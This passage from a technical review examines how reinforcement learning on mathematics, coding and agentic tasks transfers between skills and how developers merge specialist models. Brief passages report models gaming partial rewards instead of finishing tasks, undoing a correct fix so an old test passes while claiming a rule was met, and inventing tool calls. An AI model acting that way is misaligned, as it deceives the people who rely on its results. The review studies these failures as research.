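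Later results don't support this as a general rule. Cheng, Hao and colleagues found that on AIME their 7-billion-weight model fell behind its base model at 64 attempts, but their 32-billion-weight model stayed ahead throughout. On Zebra puzzles, in which the solver combines clues to work out who owns what, both models solved more problems after RL. They also recovered some of the coverage lost to RL by making the models' output more random. When Yue and colleagues tried something similar earlier, their base model still came out ahead.

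Cheng, Huang and colleagues measured success in up to 1,024 attempts and found that it rose in some cases and fell in others. BoxNet is a task from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically checked reasoning problems.

| Model and test | One attempt, before and after | 1,024 attempts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, AIME 2024 | 15.7% → 33.5% | 90.0% → 83.3% |
| Qwen, AIME 2025 | 12.0% → 24.0% | 76.7% → 83.3% |
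| Qwen, BoxNet | 3.8% → 9.9% | 34.0% → 51.0% |
| Gemma, AIME 2025 | 18.1% → 20.5% | 66.7% → 60.0% |
| Gemma, BoxNet | 9.1% → 7.3% | 16.0% → 30.0% |

Mathematics training increased the share of BoxNet problems that Qwen could solve at all, and the share reached 67% when coding problems were added to the training. With 1,024 attempts, Gemma solved nearly twice as many problems as before, although it did worse with a single attempt.

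The AIME results are much less certain than they look as percentages, because each shift is a net change of two problems out of 30. On the 2024 problems, Qwen no longer solved one that it had previously solved three times in 1,024 attempts and another that it had solved once. Another batch of attempts could easily have given a different result.

Some changes on individual problems are too large to be chance. On one CodeContests problem, which asks for the sum of the differences between all pairs in a long list, the untrained Qwen model succeeded 375 times. After training on mathematics and code, it failed all 1,024 times because every program it wrote was too slow. On another problem, the model went from no successes to 74.

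Even the BoxNet gain doesn't prove that RL created a new strategy. If training raises a model's success rate on a problem from one in 10,000 to one in 500, its chance of solving it within 1,024 attempts goes from about 10% to 87%. An experimenter would probably see the problem go from unsolved to solved, even though the model could occasionally solve it before training. Failure on any finite number of attempts can't prove that a model lacks an ability altogether.

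This dispute matters less than it seems for the claim that training one skill improves another. A model that solves more coding problems after mathematics training has improved at coding, even if it could already have solved them given a thousand attempts. Most users want the first answer to be right. The dispute matters more for how long the gains can continue, because training that only makes a model use its existing strategies more often can't take it beyond what those strategies can do.

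### Code in pretraining

The experiments so far start with a model already trained on an enormous amount of code, which may be why mathematics and programming are connected. In the early 2020s, researchers began to suspect that code helps language models reason, because models trained on a lot of it were also good at step-by-step problems in ordinary language. The idea is plausible, since a program sets out each step explicitly and later steps depend on earlier ones. But those models differed from others in many other ways, so the observation didn't show that code was the cause.

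A direct test would pretrain two models on equal amounts of data, one with code and one with other text in its place, and compare their reasoning. More recently, researchers have also asked what kind of code data is most useful. In *Understanding by Reconstruction*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that a finished program omits most of the reasoning behind it, such as planning and debugging. They had a language model reconstruct this process for about 300,000 software repositories. Each reconstruction is an imagined record of a developer planning the project, reading files and writing the code, and it ends with the real program.

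The researchers then continued pretraining Llama-3-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, on 20 billion tokens. Every version received the same data except for 12%, which was either raw code or reconstructed records. They report that the records improved coding, reasoning and agentic performance. The advantage over raw code was small on tests of understanding long texts. At 32,768 tokens, the best version scored 84.4 on one test and 62.7 on another, compared with 83.2 and 61.0 for raw code.

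All the versions trained on code, so this experiment can't show how much code helps compared with ordinary text. It also can't separate the benefit of seeing how software develops from the benefit of learning from a stronger model (distillation), because the reconstructed plans came from Qwen3-30B, a newer and larger model than the one being trained.

### What small models can show about frontier models

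None of these experiments used a frontier model. The controlled RL experiments used models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights and at most a few tens of thousands of problems. They show that training on mathematics can improve coding and can also damage other skills, but the size of either effect in a much larger model is unknown.

The evidence on whether model size affects transfer is mixed. Cheng, Hao and colleagues found very similar patterns of transfer in their 7- and 32-billion-weight models. Hu and colleagues compared existing models and found that larger versions gained more in the areas they had trained on, without a matching gain in other areas. Cheng, Hao and colleagues also found that with many attempts at AIME problems, their larger model kept its advantage over the model before RL, while the smaller one lost it. This suggests that findings about the limits of RL may not hold for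 stronger models.

The heavy use of Qwen models is another problem. Cheng, Hao and colleagues cite earlier work in which Qwen models got better at mathematics even when the rewards were random or wrong, while other families of models benefited much less. If meaningless rewards can improve a model's mathematics, some of the coding gains after mathematics training may also come from RL in general rather than from anything the model learned about mathematics. Training another copy with random rewards would help separate these two effects.

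Frontier developers also train for longer and on many kinds of task at once. Cheng, Huang and colleagues tested how well results from a short run predict those from a longer one. They fitted curves to Qwen's scores over the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the computing power. The curves predicted mathematics scores well but coding and planning scores much less reliably. Predicting from a model of this size how much mathematics training would improve a frontier model's coding is even harder.

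## How models learn to use tools and whether this helps or hinders reasoning

In most of the experiments so far, the model wrote one answer and a program checked it. An agent's task is different because each action affects what the model sees next. Agentic reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding its attempts at such tasks. Some studies find that it improves skills well outside the training tasks, while others find that tool use and reasoning interfere with each other.

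### Training on whole tasks

Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, describe a typical version. They work for Surge AI, a company that sells training data to AI developers. The model attempts each task eight times, each time in an isolated copy of the software environment. After each attempt, a program checks the state of the environment and assigns a reward. Training then compares the eight rewards and adjusts the model's weights, using the same kind of group-relative advantage as DeepSeek's R1.

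The record of an attempt contains the model's reasoning and tool calls, along with the file contents, search results and error messages that the environment returns. Training leaves the environment's text out of the loss, the quantity that determines how the weights change. Otherwise, a successful attempt would also train the model to produce the error messages it had read. The environment's text can still affect everything the model writes afterwards.

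As with R1, every step of an attempt gets the same credit, which matters more in long tasks. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, an earlier Surge AI study of office work, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) report that successful attempts usually took 30 to 40 rounds of tool calls and 80,000 to 100,000 tokens. They first tried rewarding the opening portions of an attempt, but the model learned to do well on those portions instead of finishing the task, so they went back to one reward per attempt.

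Developers often begin with supervised fine-tuning, so that the model has seen examples of tool use before it has to succeed by itself. The quality of these examples seems to matter a great deal. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared two sets of examples. One came from earlier work that took written solutions and replaced some of the steps with tool calls. The other recorded complete attempts to solve problems with tools, including failed calls and changes of plan. A 4-billion-weight Qwen model averaged 4.4% on AIME 2024 after fine-tuning on the first set and 33.2% after fine-tuning on the second. Yu and colleagues think the complete records show when and why to use a tool, as well as how. The two sets came from different sources, though, so other differences may have contributed.

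### Why hard tasks teach little

As in R1's training, a group of attempts teaches the model nothing if all the rewards are equal. If each attempt passes with probability q, the chance of this with eight attempts and a pass/fail reward is

q⁸ + (1 − q)⁸.

If a model solves a task in 10% of its attempts, all eight attempts in a group fail 43% of the time. At a 5% success rate, this rises to 66%, so the model learns nothing from about two-thirds of the groups, although the developer has paid for eight long attempts in each.

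Choosing easier problems is one remedy. Yu and colleagues trained two models on the same 30,000 problems. The stronger one kept improving, but the weaker one stalled with an average reward near zero. They then had the weaker model attempt every problem eight times, discarded those it always or never solved, and rebalanced the rest by difficulty. The weaker model improved again when trained on this selection. But this method discards the hardest problems, which may be the ones the developer most wants the model to learn to solve.

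Partial credit keeps some of those tasks useful. In the coding study, Mehta and colleagues used this reward for changes to software repositories:

reward = share of the new requirements' checks passed × (1 if every existing feature still works, otherwise 0).

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task with 12 checks, and four attempts pass nine checks while four pass six. A pass/fail reward would be zero for all eight. With partial credit, the rewards are 0.75 and 0.5, so the better attempts have an advantage of +1 and the worse ones −1. If one of the better attempts also breaks an existing feature, its reward drops to zero and its advantage to about −2.3, so the model can't gain by breaking old features to add new ones.

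The office study had a more generous reward. An attempt that met fewer than half of the criteria could still earn up to 0.40 for making six tool calls, using more than three different tools and finishing normally. In a check with four attempts per task, at least one attempt passed fully on only 16.8% of tasks, but at least one earned some reward on 82.7%. This partial credit gives a weak model something to learn from, but it also rewards activity that may achieve nothing.

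### Results on six coding benchmarks

In the coding study, Mehta and colleagues trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a Moonshot model with a trillion weights, on 1,700 tasks written by experts. In 1,000 of them, the model had to change a real repository, and in the other 700 it had to produce something at the command line. They used no supervised fine-tuning and went through the tasks about once. The model then improved on all six benchmarks they tried:

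| Benchmark | Tasks | Before | After | Gain in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 60.1% | 64.8% | 4.7 (−0.2 to 9.7) |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 31.0% | 43.4% | 12.4 (−0.2 to 24.4) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 67.4% | 82.0% | 14.6 (1.8 to 26.8) |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | 1.4% | 12.1% | 10.7 (2.5 to 20.8) |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 7.6 (0.6 to 16.5) |
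| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 5.0% | 25.0% | 20.0 (−3.2 to 42.3) |

The largest gain, from one success in 20 to five, is also the least certain. It came on SWE-Marathon, where the tasks involve building complete systems and can take many hours. Terminal-Bench 4 is a revision of Terminal-Bench 3, so those two results aren't independent. Even so, when the researchers pooled all five sets of tasks, the overall gain was large enough that it would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 times if training had made no difference. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, though less so, for the gain on the three sets released after the training tasks were collected, so exposure to the test material probably doesn't explain the improvement.

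To find out what had changed, the researchers looked at the original model's failures on DeepSWE, most of which were close to success. The median failed attempt passed 86% of the tests for the new feature, and 84% of failed attempts left all the existing features working. In one task with 20 requirements, the original model built nearly everything but put two functions in the wrong place, which caused 16 of the 137 tests to fail. The trained model put them in the right place and passed.

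In another case, the trained model had to write a file decompressor without an existing program to compare it with. It first wrote a compressor so that it could compress test files and check that the decompressor recovered them. Its training had included no compression tasks. Mehta and colleagues conclude that training taught the model "a way of finishing work", since it already had most of the technical knowledge.

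The near-misses fit this interpretation. But the researchers chose their before-and-after examples from tasks that the model failed before training and passed afterwards, which would make almost any training look beneficial. They also ran the training and each of their own tests only once. Gains can vary by chance between training runs, and the confidence intervals don't account for this. The researchers didn't train a second model on a pass/fail reward for comparison, so the effect of partial credit is unknown. Surge AI has a commercial interest in showing that expert-written tasks work, though it published enough detail for readers to see which gains are uncertain.

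The training tasks and all six benchmarks involve agentic coding. The results show that practice on some coding tasks can help a model with new and longer ones, including in harnesses it hadn't trained in. They don't show whether the model got better or worse at mathematics, or at writing a short program without tools.

### From office work to software repair

The earlier study tested transfer between less similar kinds of work, from office tasks to software. The model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, trained on 363 tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, calendars and web searches, none of which involved software engineering.

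| Benchmark | What it tests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolathlon | Long tasks with many tools | 22.2% | 31.8% |
| τ²-bench | Customer service | 54.8% | 60.1% |
| BFCL-V4 | Calling functions correctly | 55.7% | 59.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software repair | 20.5% | 26.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Command-line work | 44.9% | 47.7% |

The gain on SWE-Bench Pro is the most interesting, because it can't have come from office tasks that resembled the test. A companion paper, *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), compares the model's behaviour before and after training. After training, the model ran a standard test program in 73.3% of repair attempts, up from 37.5%. It also reread less of what it had already seen and added an average of 112 lines, down from 416.

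The paper gives pairs of examples from the two kinds of work. In an office task, the original model chose courses for a student and noted that they all had to be at second-year level. Later, while fixing an overloaded semester, it added a first-year course and said that every course met the rule. In a repair task, it correctly changed how a program handled line endings, then found an old test that expected the previous behaviour and undid the change so that the test would pass. The trained model avoided both mistakes. Avoiding them required keeping the original goal in mind while dealing with a smaller problem, which is useful in both kinds of work.

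Training also seems to have made the model fail some tasks it could previously solve. SWE-Bench Pro has 731 tasks, so a gain of 5.8 points is a net gain of about 42 tasks. Ritchie and colleagues list 77 tasks that only the trained model solved, which implies that it failed about 35 that the original model had solved. They analysed the 77 but not the 35. These counts are approximate and may come from slightly different runs, because the paper also lists 12 newly solved office tasks, while its published scores imply that the trained model solved only 11 in total.

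It is also unclear which part of the training helped. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the model on 3,000 successful attempts at office tasks by a stronger model, Kimi K2.6. The fine-tuned model may have picked up Kimi's general habits, such as checking its work. The reward for making tool calls and finishing normally could also have made it more persistent. Nobody trained another copy on an equal amount of software repair, which might have produced a much larger gain.

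This is good evidence that agentic training can raise a coding score, but the score can rise without the model getting better at coding. As in the earlier three-skill calculation, the office training could have raised the pass rate by improving tool use alone. A model that is better at searching might even find the original repair in a repository's history, as GPT-5.6 Sol often did. Testing both versions of the model on LiveCodeBench, which requires no tools, would help show whether coding itself improved.

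*CrossEnv* (2026) adds to Surge AI's evidence of transfer between agentic tasks. It trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on automatically generated tasks that span several software environments. The 8-billion-weight model's score rose from 1.7 to 10.8 on DeepPlanning, which tests planning under constraints; from 7.0 to 14.0 on VitaBench, whose tasks require several online services; and from 14.4 to 23.6 on Claw-Eval, a set of general assistant tasks.

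### Measuring interference between reasoning and tool use

A model's skills can interfere with each other even as it improves at a task, if it improves less than the separate gains from each skill would predict. In *Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this interference in models that answered factual questions by alternating between written reasoning and searches of Wikipedia. They counted the words of each search query as tool use and everything else the model wrote as reasoning. Reasoning here means the thinking between searches, which is much narrower than skill at mathematics or science.

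They compared the original model with three trained versions. In one, only the reasoning tokens affected the weights. In another, only the search queries did, and in the joint version both did. All three trained on the same data with the same settings. Each model then answered every test question 50 times, which gave an estimate of its chance of success, p. The researchers converted this to log-odds:

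L = ln(p / (1 − p)).

L is 0 at 50%, positive above that and negative below. Log-odds are convenient because adding to them can never push a probability above 100%. If b is the original model's log-odds, t the gain from training tool use alone, r the gain from training reasoning alone and i the interaction between them, then

L(base) = b

L(tool-only) = b + t

L(reasoning-only) = b + r

L(joint) = b + t + r + i.

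Subtracting the second and third lines from the fourth and adding the first leaves

i = L(joint) − L(tool-only) − L(reasoning-only) + L(base).

A negative i means interference. The full method also uses two combinations of separately trained models to split t and r into smaller parts, but those parts cancel out of this formula.

Suppose the joint model answers a question correctly 70% of the time, each single-skill model 50% and the original model 20%. The log-odds are 0.85, 0, 0 and −1.39, so

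i = 0.85 − 0 − 0 − 1.39 = −0.54.

Without interference, the joint model would have reached 80%. It fell short, so by this measure the two skills interfere, but it still scored highest of the four models, 20 points above either single-skill version.

Li and colleagues found a negative interaction for most questions, across two model families and several question sets. But the sign of the interaction can depend on the scale. If the original model scores 5%, each single-skill model 20% and the joint model 45%, then the interaction i is −0.37. In percentage points, the same results look like cooperation, because adding the two 15-point gains to the original 5% gives only 35%.

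Easy questions create another problem. Suppose the original model gets 25 of 50 answers right, each single-skill model gets 49 and the joint model gets all 50. A perfect score has infinite log-odds, so the researchers have to smooth the counts slightly. If they add half a right answer and half a wrong one to each model's count, i is about −2.4, even though the joint model made no mistakes. Li and colleagues found that interference was concentrated on questions that the single-skill models answered well, so some of that interference may be a product of the measure.

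### Separate weights for the two skills

Li and colleagues looked for the cause in the gradients, the directions in which training pushes the model's weights. Gradients from the reasoning in different attempts pointed in similar directions, and so did those from different search queries. But the reasoning gradients were nearly at right angles to the search gradients. They argue that training on both forces the weights in a compromise direction that suits neither.

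Gradients at right angles don't by themselves prove that two skills conflict. Suppose moving north improves reasoning and moving east improves search. A small step north doesn't affect search, so taking both steps gives the full benefit of each. A compromise is necessary only if the total distance is limited. If the model can move just one unit, going north-east gives each skill about 71% of the progress it would have made alone. For the skills to conflict, the gradients would have to point in partly opposite directions, or the effects would have to change as the steps get larger. The gradient measurements are consistent with interference, but they don't explain it.

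A second experiment gives stronger evidence. The researchers froze the original weights and added two adapters, small sets of extra weights that training can change. One adapter is active when the model writes reasoning and the other when it writes a search query, so neither kind of training can disturb the other. They call the method DART. The table gives average accuracy on question-answering tests, compared with ordinary joint training:

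| Model | Shared weights | Separate adapters | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Base | 30.3% | 40.5% | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 33.6% | 39.9% | 6.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 35.0% | 41.6% | 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 39.6% | 42.0% | 2.4 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 44.3% | 46.4% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 48.0% | 49.7% | 1.7 |

A single adapter of the same total size did about as well as ordinary training, so the extra weights don't explain the gain. When the researchers gave both models the same search results, the one with separate adapters still answered more accurately. Its own searches also found relevant documents more often. Separate adapters therefore seem to have helped with both reasoning and search.

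The method also raised average accuracy on questions that require SQL database queries, from 71.6% to 73.1%. But the benefit on question answering was much smaller for models that already did well, and less than two points for the largest model. (That model's average covers four tests, while the others cover seven.) It is unknown whether the benefit would disappear in a frontier model. The models had 3 to 14 billion weights and could take at most four actions per question, far fewer than a software task needs.

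These results are consistent with Surge AI's. Mehta and colleagues found that a model improved after training, while Li and colleagues found that joint training doesn't capture the full benefit of training each part. Joint training still helped in Li and colleagues' experiments, where the 3-billion-weight Instruct model averaged 33.6% with it, compared with 22.4% after reinforcement learning on reasoning without search.

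### Invented tool calls

A model that has learned to solve problems with tools may try to use one that doesn't exist. Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, wrote 296 requests that each need a particular tool, such as a question about the current time in a certain village. They withheld that tool, giving the model no tools in one version of the test and an irrelevant one in the other, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The correct response was to admit that it couldn't help. Another language model judged whether the tested model had invented a tool or misused the irrelevant one.

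Researchers trained one version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write out its reasoning before each tool call and another to call tools directly.

| Version | Error rate with no tools | Error rate with an irrelevant tool | Average reward on tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained without written reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained with written reasoning | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |

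The version that reasoned first also improved from 13.6% to 23.5% on a separate test of multi-turn tool calls, although it became much worse at recognising when it had no tools.

Yin and colleagues attribute most of the increase in errors to the reasoning step. But the version with that step also gained about four times as much reward from training. Perhaps any method that made the model equally good at using tools would have made it equally unlikely to go without them. A fairer comparison would match the two versions by reward instead of by the amount of training.

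Another experiment avoids this problem because it used no tools in training. Yin and colleagues trained the model with reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems, and its error rate on both versions of the tool test rose as its mathematics improved. Training in reasoning therefore interfered with agentic skill. This may be because every training problem has an answer, so the model is never rewarded for saying that it can't give one.

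Turning on extended reasoning in an already trained model had a smaller effect. With no tools available, Qwen3-8B made errors on 4.1% of requests without extended reasoning and 5.4% with it, a difference of about four requests. With an irrelevant tool, its error rate rose from 36.2% to 56.8%. The larger Qwen3-32B's error rate rose from 5.1% to 8.8% with no tools and from 46.6% to 50.7% with an irrelevant tool. The much lower error rates with no tools suggest that reasoning doesn't inevitably cause the near-total failure seen in the older model.

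Yin and colleagues also tried two ways to correct the problem. Instructions in the prompt helped only slightly. Training on pairs of better and worse responses reduced the errors considerably but made the model less useful at ordinary tasks. They call this trade-off unavoidable, but testing two remedies isn't enough to show that. An obvious next test would be to include impossible requests in the original training and reward the model for declining them.

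There is a small sign of the same problem in the office-work study. The model's overall score on BFCL-V4 rose, but Mehta and colleagues report that it did slightly worse on the benchmark's hallucination tests.

### Overthinking in agents

Models can also reason instead of acting. In *The Danger of Overthinking*, Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) studied 4,018 attempts by 19 models at tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They describe three ways a model relies too much on its own predictions. It may keep planning without doing anything, issue several dependent actions without waiting for the first result, or stop because it expects an outcome it hasn't checked.

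A language model gave each attempt an overthinking score from 0 to 10, without being told whether the repair had worked. Four experts scored 20 of the attempts, and their scores agreed well with the automatic ones. Reasoning models scored nearly three times as high as other models, and models with higher scores solved fewer tasks.

This doesn't show that thinking caused the failures. A hard task can make a model both plan for longer and fail more often. One of the three patterns, stopping too early, is itself close to a failure. OpenAI's o1 solved more tasks when it thought more, 29.1% at high effort compared with 21.0% at low effort, so the score evidently measures something other than the amount of thinking. It couldn't have measured o1's thinking directly, because OpenAI hides the model's chain of thought and the judge had access only to its actions.

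The overthinking score was still useful for choosing between attempts. Running o1 once on every task cost about $1,400 at high effort and $400 at low effort. When Cuadron and colleagues ran it twice per task at low effort and kept the attempt with the lower score, it solved 27.3% of the tasks for $800. With three attempts per task, it solved 30.3%, slightly more than a single high-effort run, and still cost less.

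Many of these early reasoning models had little or no training as agents. Later work suggests that a model can learn a better balance. Yu and colleagues found that agents that made fewer, more deliberate tool calls did better than those that called tools constantly or reasoned at length without them. In Surge AI's coding study, training reduced the median number of steps on DeepSWE from 150 to 98 while the success rate rose. The trained model also checked its work more carefully, so it must have saved steps elsewhere. But the number of steps doesn't measure how long the model thought before each one.

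## How developers combine the three skills in one model

Li and colleagues found that training on reasoning and search together fell short of the gains from training on each separately. Developers that want one model for everything face the same problem on a much larger scale. Several developers of open-weight models have published their solutions, and most train specialist models and then merge them.

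### GLM-4.5, stage by stage

*GLM-4.5* describes a complete training process, in which Zhipu AI trained the model on 23 trillion tokens of text before any specialisation. Pretraining began mainly with general web pages. In the second stage of pretraining, the company increased the share of source code from GitHub and of pages about coding, mathematics and science.

Next comes mid-training, which uses smaller and more specialised collections of text:

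- **Repositories.** Zhipu AI joined files from the same repository into one long text, so that the model could learn how they depend on each other. It did the same with bug reports and the changes that fixed them.
- **Reasoning.** A reasoning model wrote out solutions to questions in mathematics, science and contest programming.
- **Agent records.** The last step adds long documents and artificially generated records of agents at work.

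Zhipu AI then trained separate experts for reasoning, agent tasks and general chat. It trained each one on a small set of examples and then with reinforcement learning (RL). There was no separate coding expert. The reasoning expert covered code generation along with mathematics and science, and the agent expert covered software repair along with web search. This division resembles the results for DeepSeek's R1, in which contest programming improved along with mathematics while software repair barely improved.

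The reason for separating the experts may be partly practical. An attempt at a software task can take so long that other machines would sit idle waiting for it, so for these tasks Zhipu AI let some machines keep generating attempts while others updated the model. For mathematics and code generation, it used the same machines for both.

To merge the experts, Zhipu AI collected millions of examples from them. It removed truncated text, wrong answers and tool-use attempts that hadn't reached the expected end state, then fine-tuned the base model on the rest. A final round of RL improved general behaviour, such as following instructions, and corrected faults such as mixing languages.

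### Four later recipes

Developers changed their methods quickly after that. *DeepSeek-V3.2* came out in December 2025, and Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report*, *GLM-5* and *DeepSeek-V4* followed in 2026.

| Model | Training before the merger | How the developer merged the skills |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Specialists in mathematics, programming, logic, general agent tasks, agentic coding and web search | Fine-tuning on the specialists' answers, then one round of RL on all kinds of task |
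| MiMo-V2-Flash | Specialists in web search, agentic coding, tool use, mathematics, general reasoning and safety | Distillation on the new model's own answers |
| GLM-5 | Mainly one model, with RL on reasoning, then agent tasks, then general use | Distillation from its own earlier versions |
| DeepSeek-V4 | More than ten specialists, including mathematics and coding | Distillation on the new model's own answers |

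DeepSeek reports that V3.2 was only slightly weaker than the specialist models after fine-tuning on their answers, and that further RL eliminated the difference. DeepSeek combined reasoning, agent tasks and general behaviour in a single round of RL because models trained in successive stages tend to forget earlier skills.

Zhipu AI trained GLM-5 in successive stages, which it warns can gradually degrade skills the model learned earlier. It restored the lost skills in a final stage that used earlier versions of GLM-5 as teachers. Its description of this stage gives no figures for the loss or the recovery.

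Zhipu AI used a roughly equal mix of mathematics, science, code and reasoning with tools in GLM-5's reasoning stage, and reported "stable and significant gains" in all four. Mixing skills is evidently not always harmful, but without copies of the model trained on each area alone, nobody can tell whether separate training would have produced larger gains.

For V4, DeepSeek replaced the mixed round of RL with distillation, saying that mixed RL often degrades performance. Its earlier praise of mixing may still hold, since mixing could be better than training in sequence but worse than distillation.

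DeepSeek also trained separate V4 specialists for different amounts of thinking. Separate specialists can therefore be a convenient way to teach one model to give both short and long answers, and are not always a sign of separate skills.

Other companies also distill several teachers into one model. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade 2 among the models trained this way. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes merging twelve specialists, and *Motif 3* (2026) describes merging seven.

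### How one model learns from several specialists

In on-policy distillation, the new model (the student) writes its own answer instead of imitating a specialist's. The specialist for that kind of task assigns a probability to each token in the answer, and training brings the student's probabilities closer to the specialist's.

For one position in the answer, the quantity to minimise is

loss = sum over possible next tokens of p × ln(p / q),

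where p is the student's probability for a token and q is the specialist's. The loss, called the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

Suppose the student has written "x² = 9, so x =" and there are only three possible next tokens:

| Next token | Student at first | Mathematics specialist | Student after some training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
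| ±3 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The loss falls from 0.61 to 0.07.

A real vocabulary has over 100,000 tokens, so comparing all of them takes a lot of computation. To reduce it, developers can compare only the token the student wrote and use ln(q / p) as its reward. In the example, the untrained student gets −1.39 for writing "3" and +0.98 for writing "±3". Xiaomi used this method for MiMo-V2-Flash and could combine it with the usual rewards for correct answers. DeepSeek found that this method gives noisy updates and often makes training unstable, so it trained V4 on the full set of probabilities.

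Unlike the RL used for R1, both versions score each token separately, so a specialist model can give one bad step a low score even when the final number is correct.

The student also needs the right specialist for each request. Imagine that a customer asks for a refund. A tool-use specialist starts with a tool call 90% of the time, and a chat specialist does so 20% of the time. A student trained to match both equally would end up in proportion to the square root of the product of their probabilities:

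√(0.9 × 0.2) / (√(0.9 × 0.2) + √(0.1 × 0.8)) = 0.6.

The combined model would call the tool 60% of the time, which matches neither specialist. Developers therefore usually label each training prompt by subject and send it to one specialist, so that no prompt gets conflicting training signals. Training from different specialists can still interfere, however, because it all changes the same weights.

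### What the merged models kept and lost

Xiaomi published the most useful comparison of a student with its teachers:

| Test | Student before distillation | Best teacher | Student after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| HMMT (contest mathematics) | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| τ²-bench | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 |
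| BrowseComp (web search) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 90.1 | 90.1 (the student itself) | 86.2 |

The student equalled or slightly beat its teachers in mathematics, contest programming and customer service. In software repair, it closed 88% of the gap with the specialist (5.6 of 6.4 points). In web search, it closed only 32% (2.9 of 9.2 points), and its creative writing got worse. Xiaomi claims that the method preserves the strongest teacher's performance "across all domains", but its web search and writing results don't support this.

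Xiaomi produced the web-search teacher by supervised fine-tuning and the others in the table by RL, which may have contributed to the poor result. The student outperformed its mathematics teachers, possibly because other skills helped, but the extra rewards for correct answers could also explain its lead.

*MOPD* (2026) compares five ways of merging specialists on the same Qwen model with 30 billion weights: distillation from several teachers, mixed RL, RL in successive stages, fine-tuning on the specialists' answers, and combining the specialists' weights directly. Distillation closed 91% to 95% of the gap between student and specialist in every area, and beat the next-best method by 5.5 points on a normalised scale. If that scale runs from 0 for the original student to 100 for the specialist, the next-best method also recovered most of the gains, so the skills could coexist fairly well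 without distillation from several teachers.

Some of the remaining losses may come from differences in answer length between subjects. In a controlled test on a 3-billion-weight model, *Open-MOPD* (2026) found that the student absorbed some specialists' skills much better than others, even when every prompt went to the right teacher. This happened because training adds up the loss over tokens, so subjects with long answers have the most influence on training. For example, if half the prompts are mathematics problems with 8,000-token answers and the other half are instructions with 400-token answers, mathematics accounts for 95% of the tokens. Instruction following could lag in such a model even if it didn't conflict with mathematics.

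### Transfer reported in the recipes

Some developers report that agentic training on one kind of task improves performance on others, but they differ on how widely the gains spread. Zhipu AI reports that training GLM-4.5 on web search and software repair also improved its general tool use, though it gives no figures. Xiaomi reports that reinforcement learning in about 120,000 software environments improved performance on other agentic tasks as well as mathematics, code and general reasoning.

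DeepSeek trained its earlier model, V3.2-Exp, on agentic tasks only in code and search. This did not improve its results on τ²-bench or on MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe, two tests of using external software. DeepSeek then took the fine-tuned version of V3.2 and trained it with RL only on artificial general-purpose tasks, such as planning a trip within a budget. Its scores rose substantially on all three tests.

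DeepSeek's result may differ from GLM-4.5's because the tests were different or because the models started with different abilities. A model that has seen many examples of tool use has less to learn from practice at software repair. DeepSeek's result is still a reason not to treat agentic skill as a single skill, because practice at two kinds of agentic task did not help with a third.

DeepSeek also had to teach V3.2 to use reasoning and tools together. It had examples of reasoning without tools and of tool use without reasoning, so it prompted the model to call tools while thinking. The model managed this only some of the time, so a model can evidently have both skills without reliably combining them. But those successes were enough for RL to build on.

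V3.2 can also run with its thinking switched off, which shows how much the combination is worth:

| Test | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 72.1 | 73.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 37.1 | 46.4 |
| τ²-bench | 77.2 | 80.3 |
| MCP-Mark | 26.5 | 38.0 |

Thinking helped a great deal at the command line and with outside software, but hardly at all with software repair.

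DeepSeek trained a variant called V3.2-Speciale with RL on reasoning data alone. It beat the ordinary V3.2 on AIME 2025, by 96.0 to 93.1, and on Codeforces rating, by 2701 to 2386. The comparison can't show whether agentic training lowered the ordinary model's scores, because DeepSeek also relaxed the penalty on long answers for Speciale, which used nearly twice as many tokens on the Codeforces problems.

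The widespread use of specialists suggests that each skill needs its own practice. Developers also use specialists so that separate teams can work in parallel, each with its own reward system. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026), on a small model for phones, adds that joint RL may produce competing updates and that training the skills in sequence may make the result depend on their order.

The success of the merged models, meanwhile, suggests that one network can hold all three skills with fairly small losses. Neither observation shows how much training in one skill improves the others. A developer could train two specialists and merge them even if mathematics training did nothing for coding, and might still want a coding specialist to score a few points higher even if it helped a great deal.

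A developer could get much better evidence by testing each specialist outside its own field and comparing it with the model that all the specialists started from. For example, it could test its mathematics specialist on software repair and tool use, and its coding specialist on mathematics. Xiaomi's table omits these results because it lists only the best teacher for each test.

### Training environments by domain

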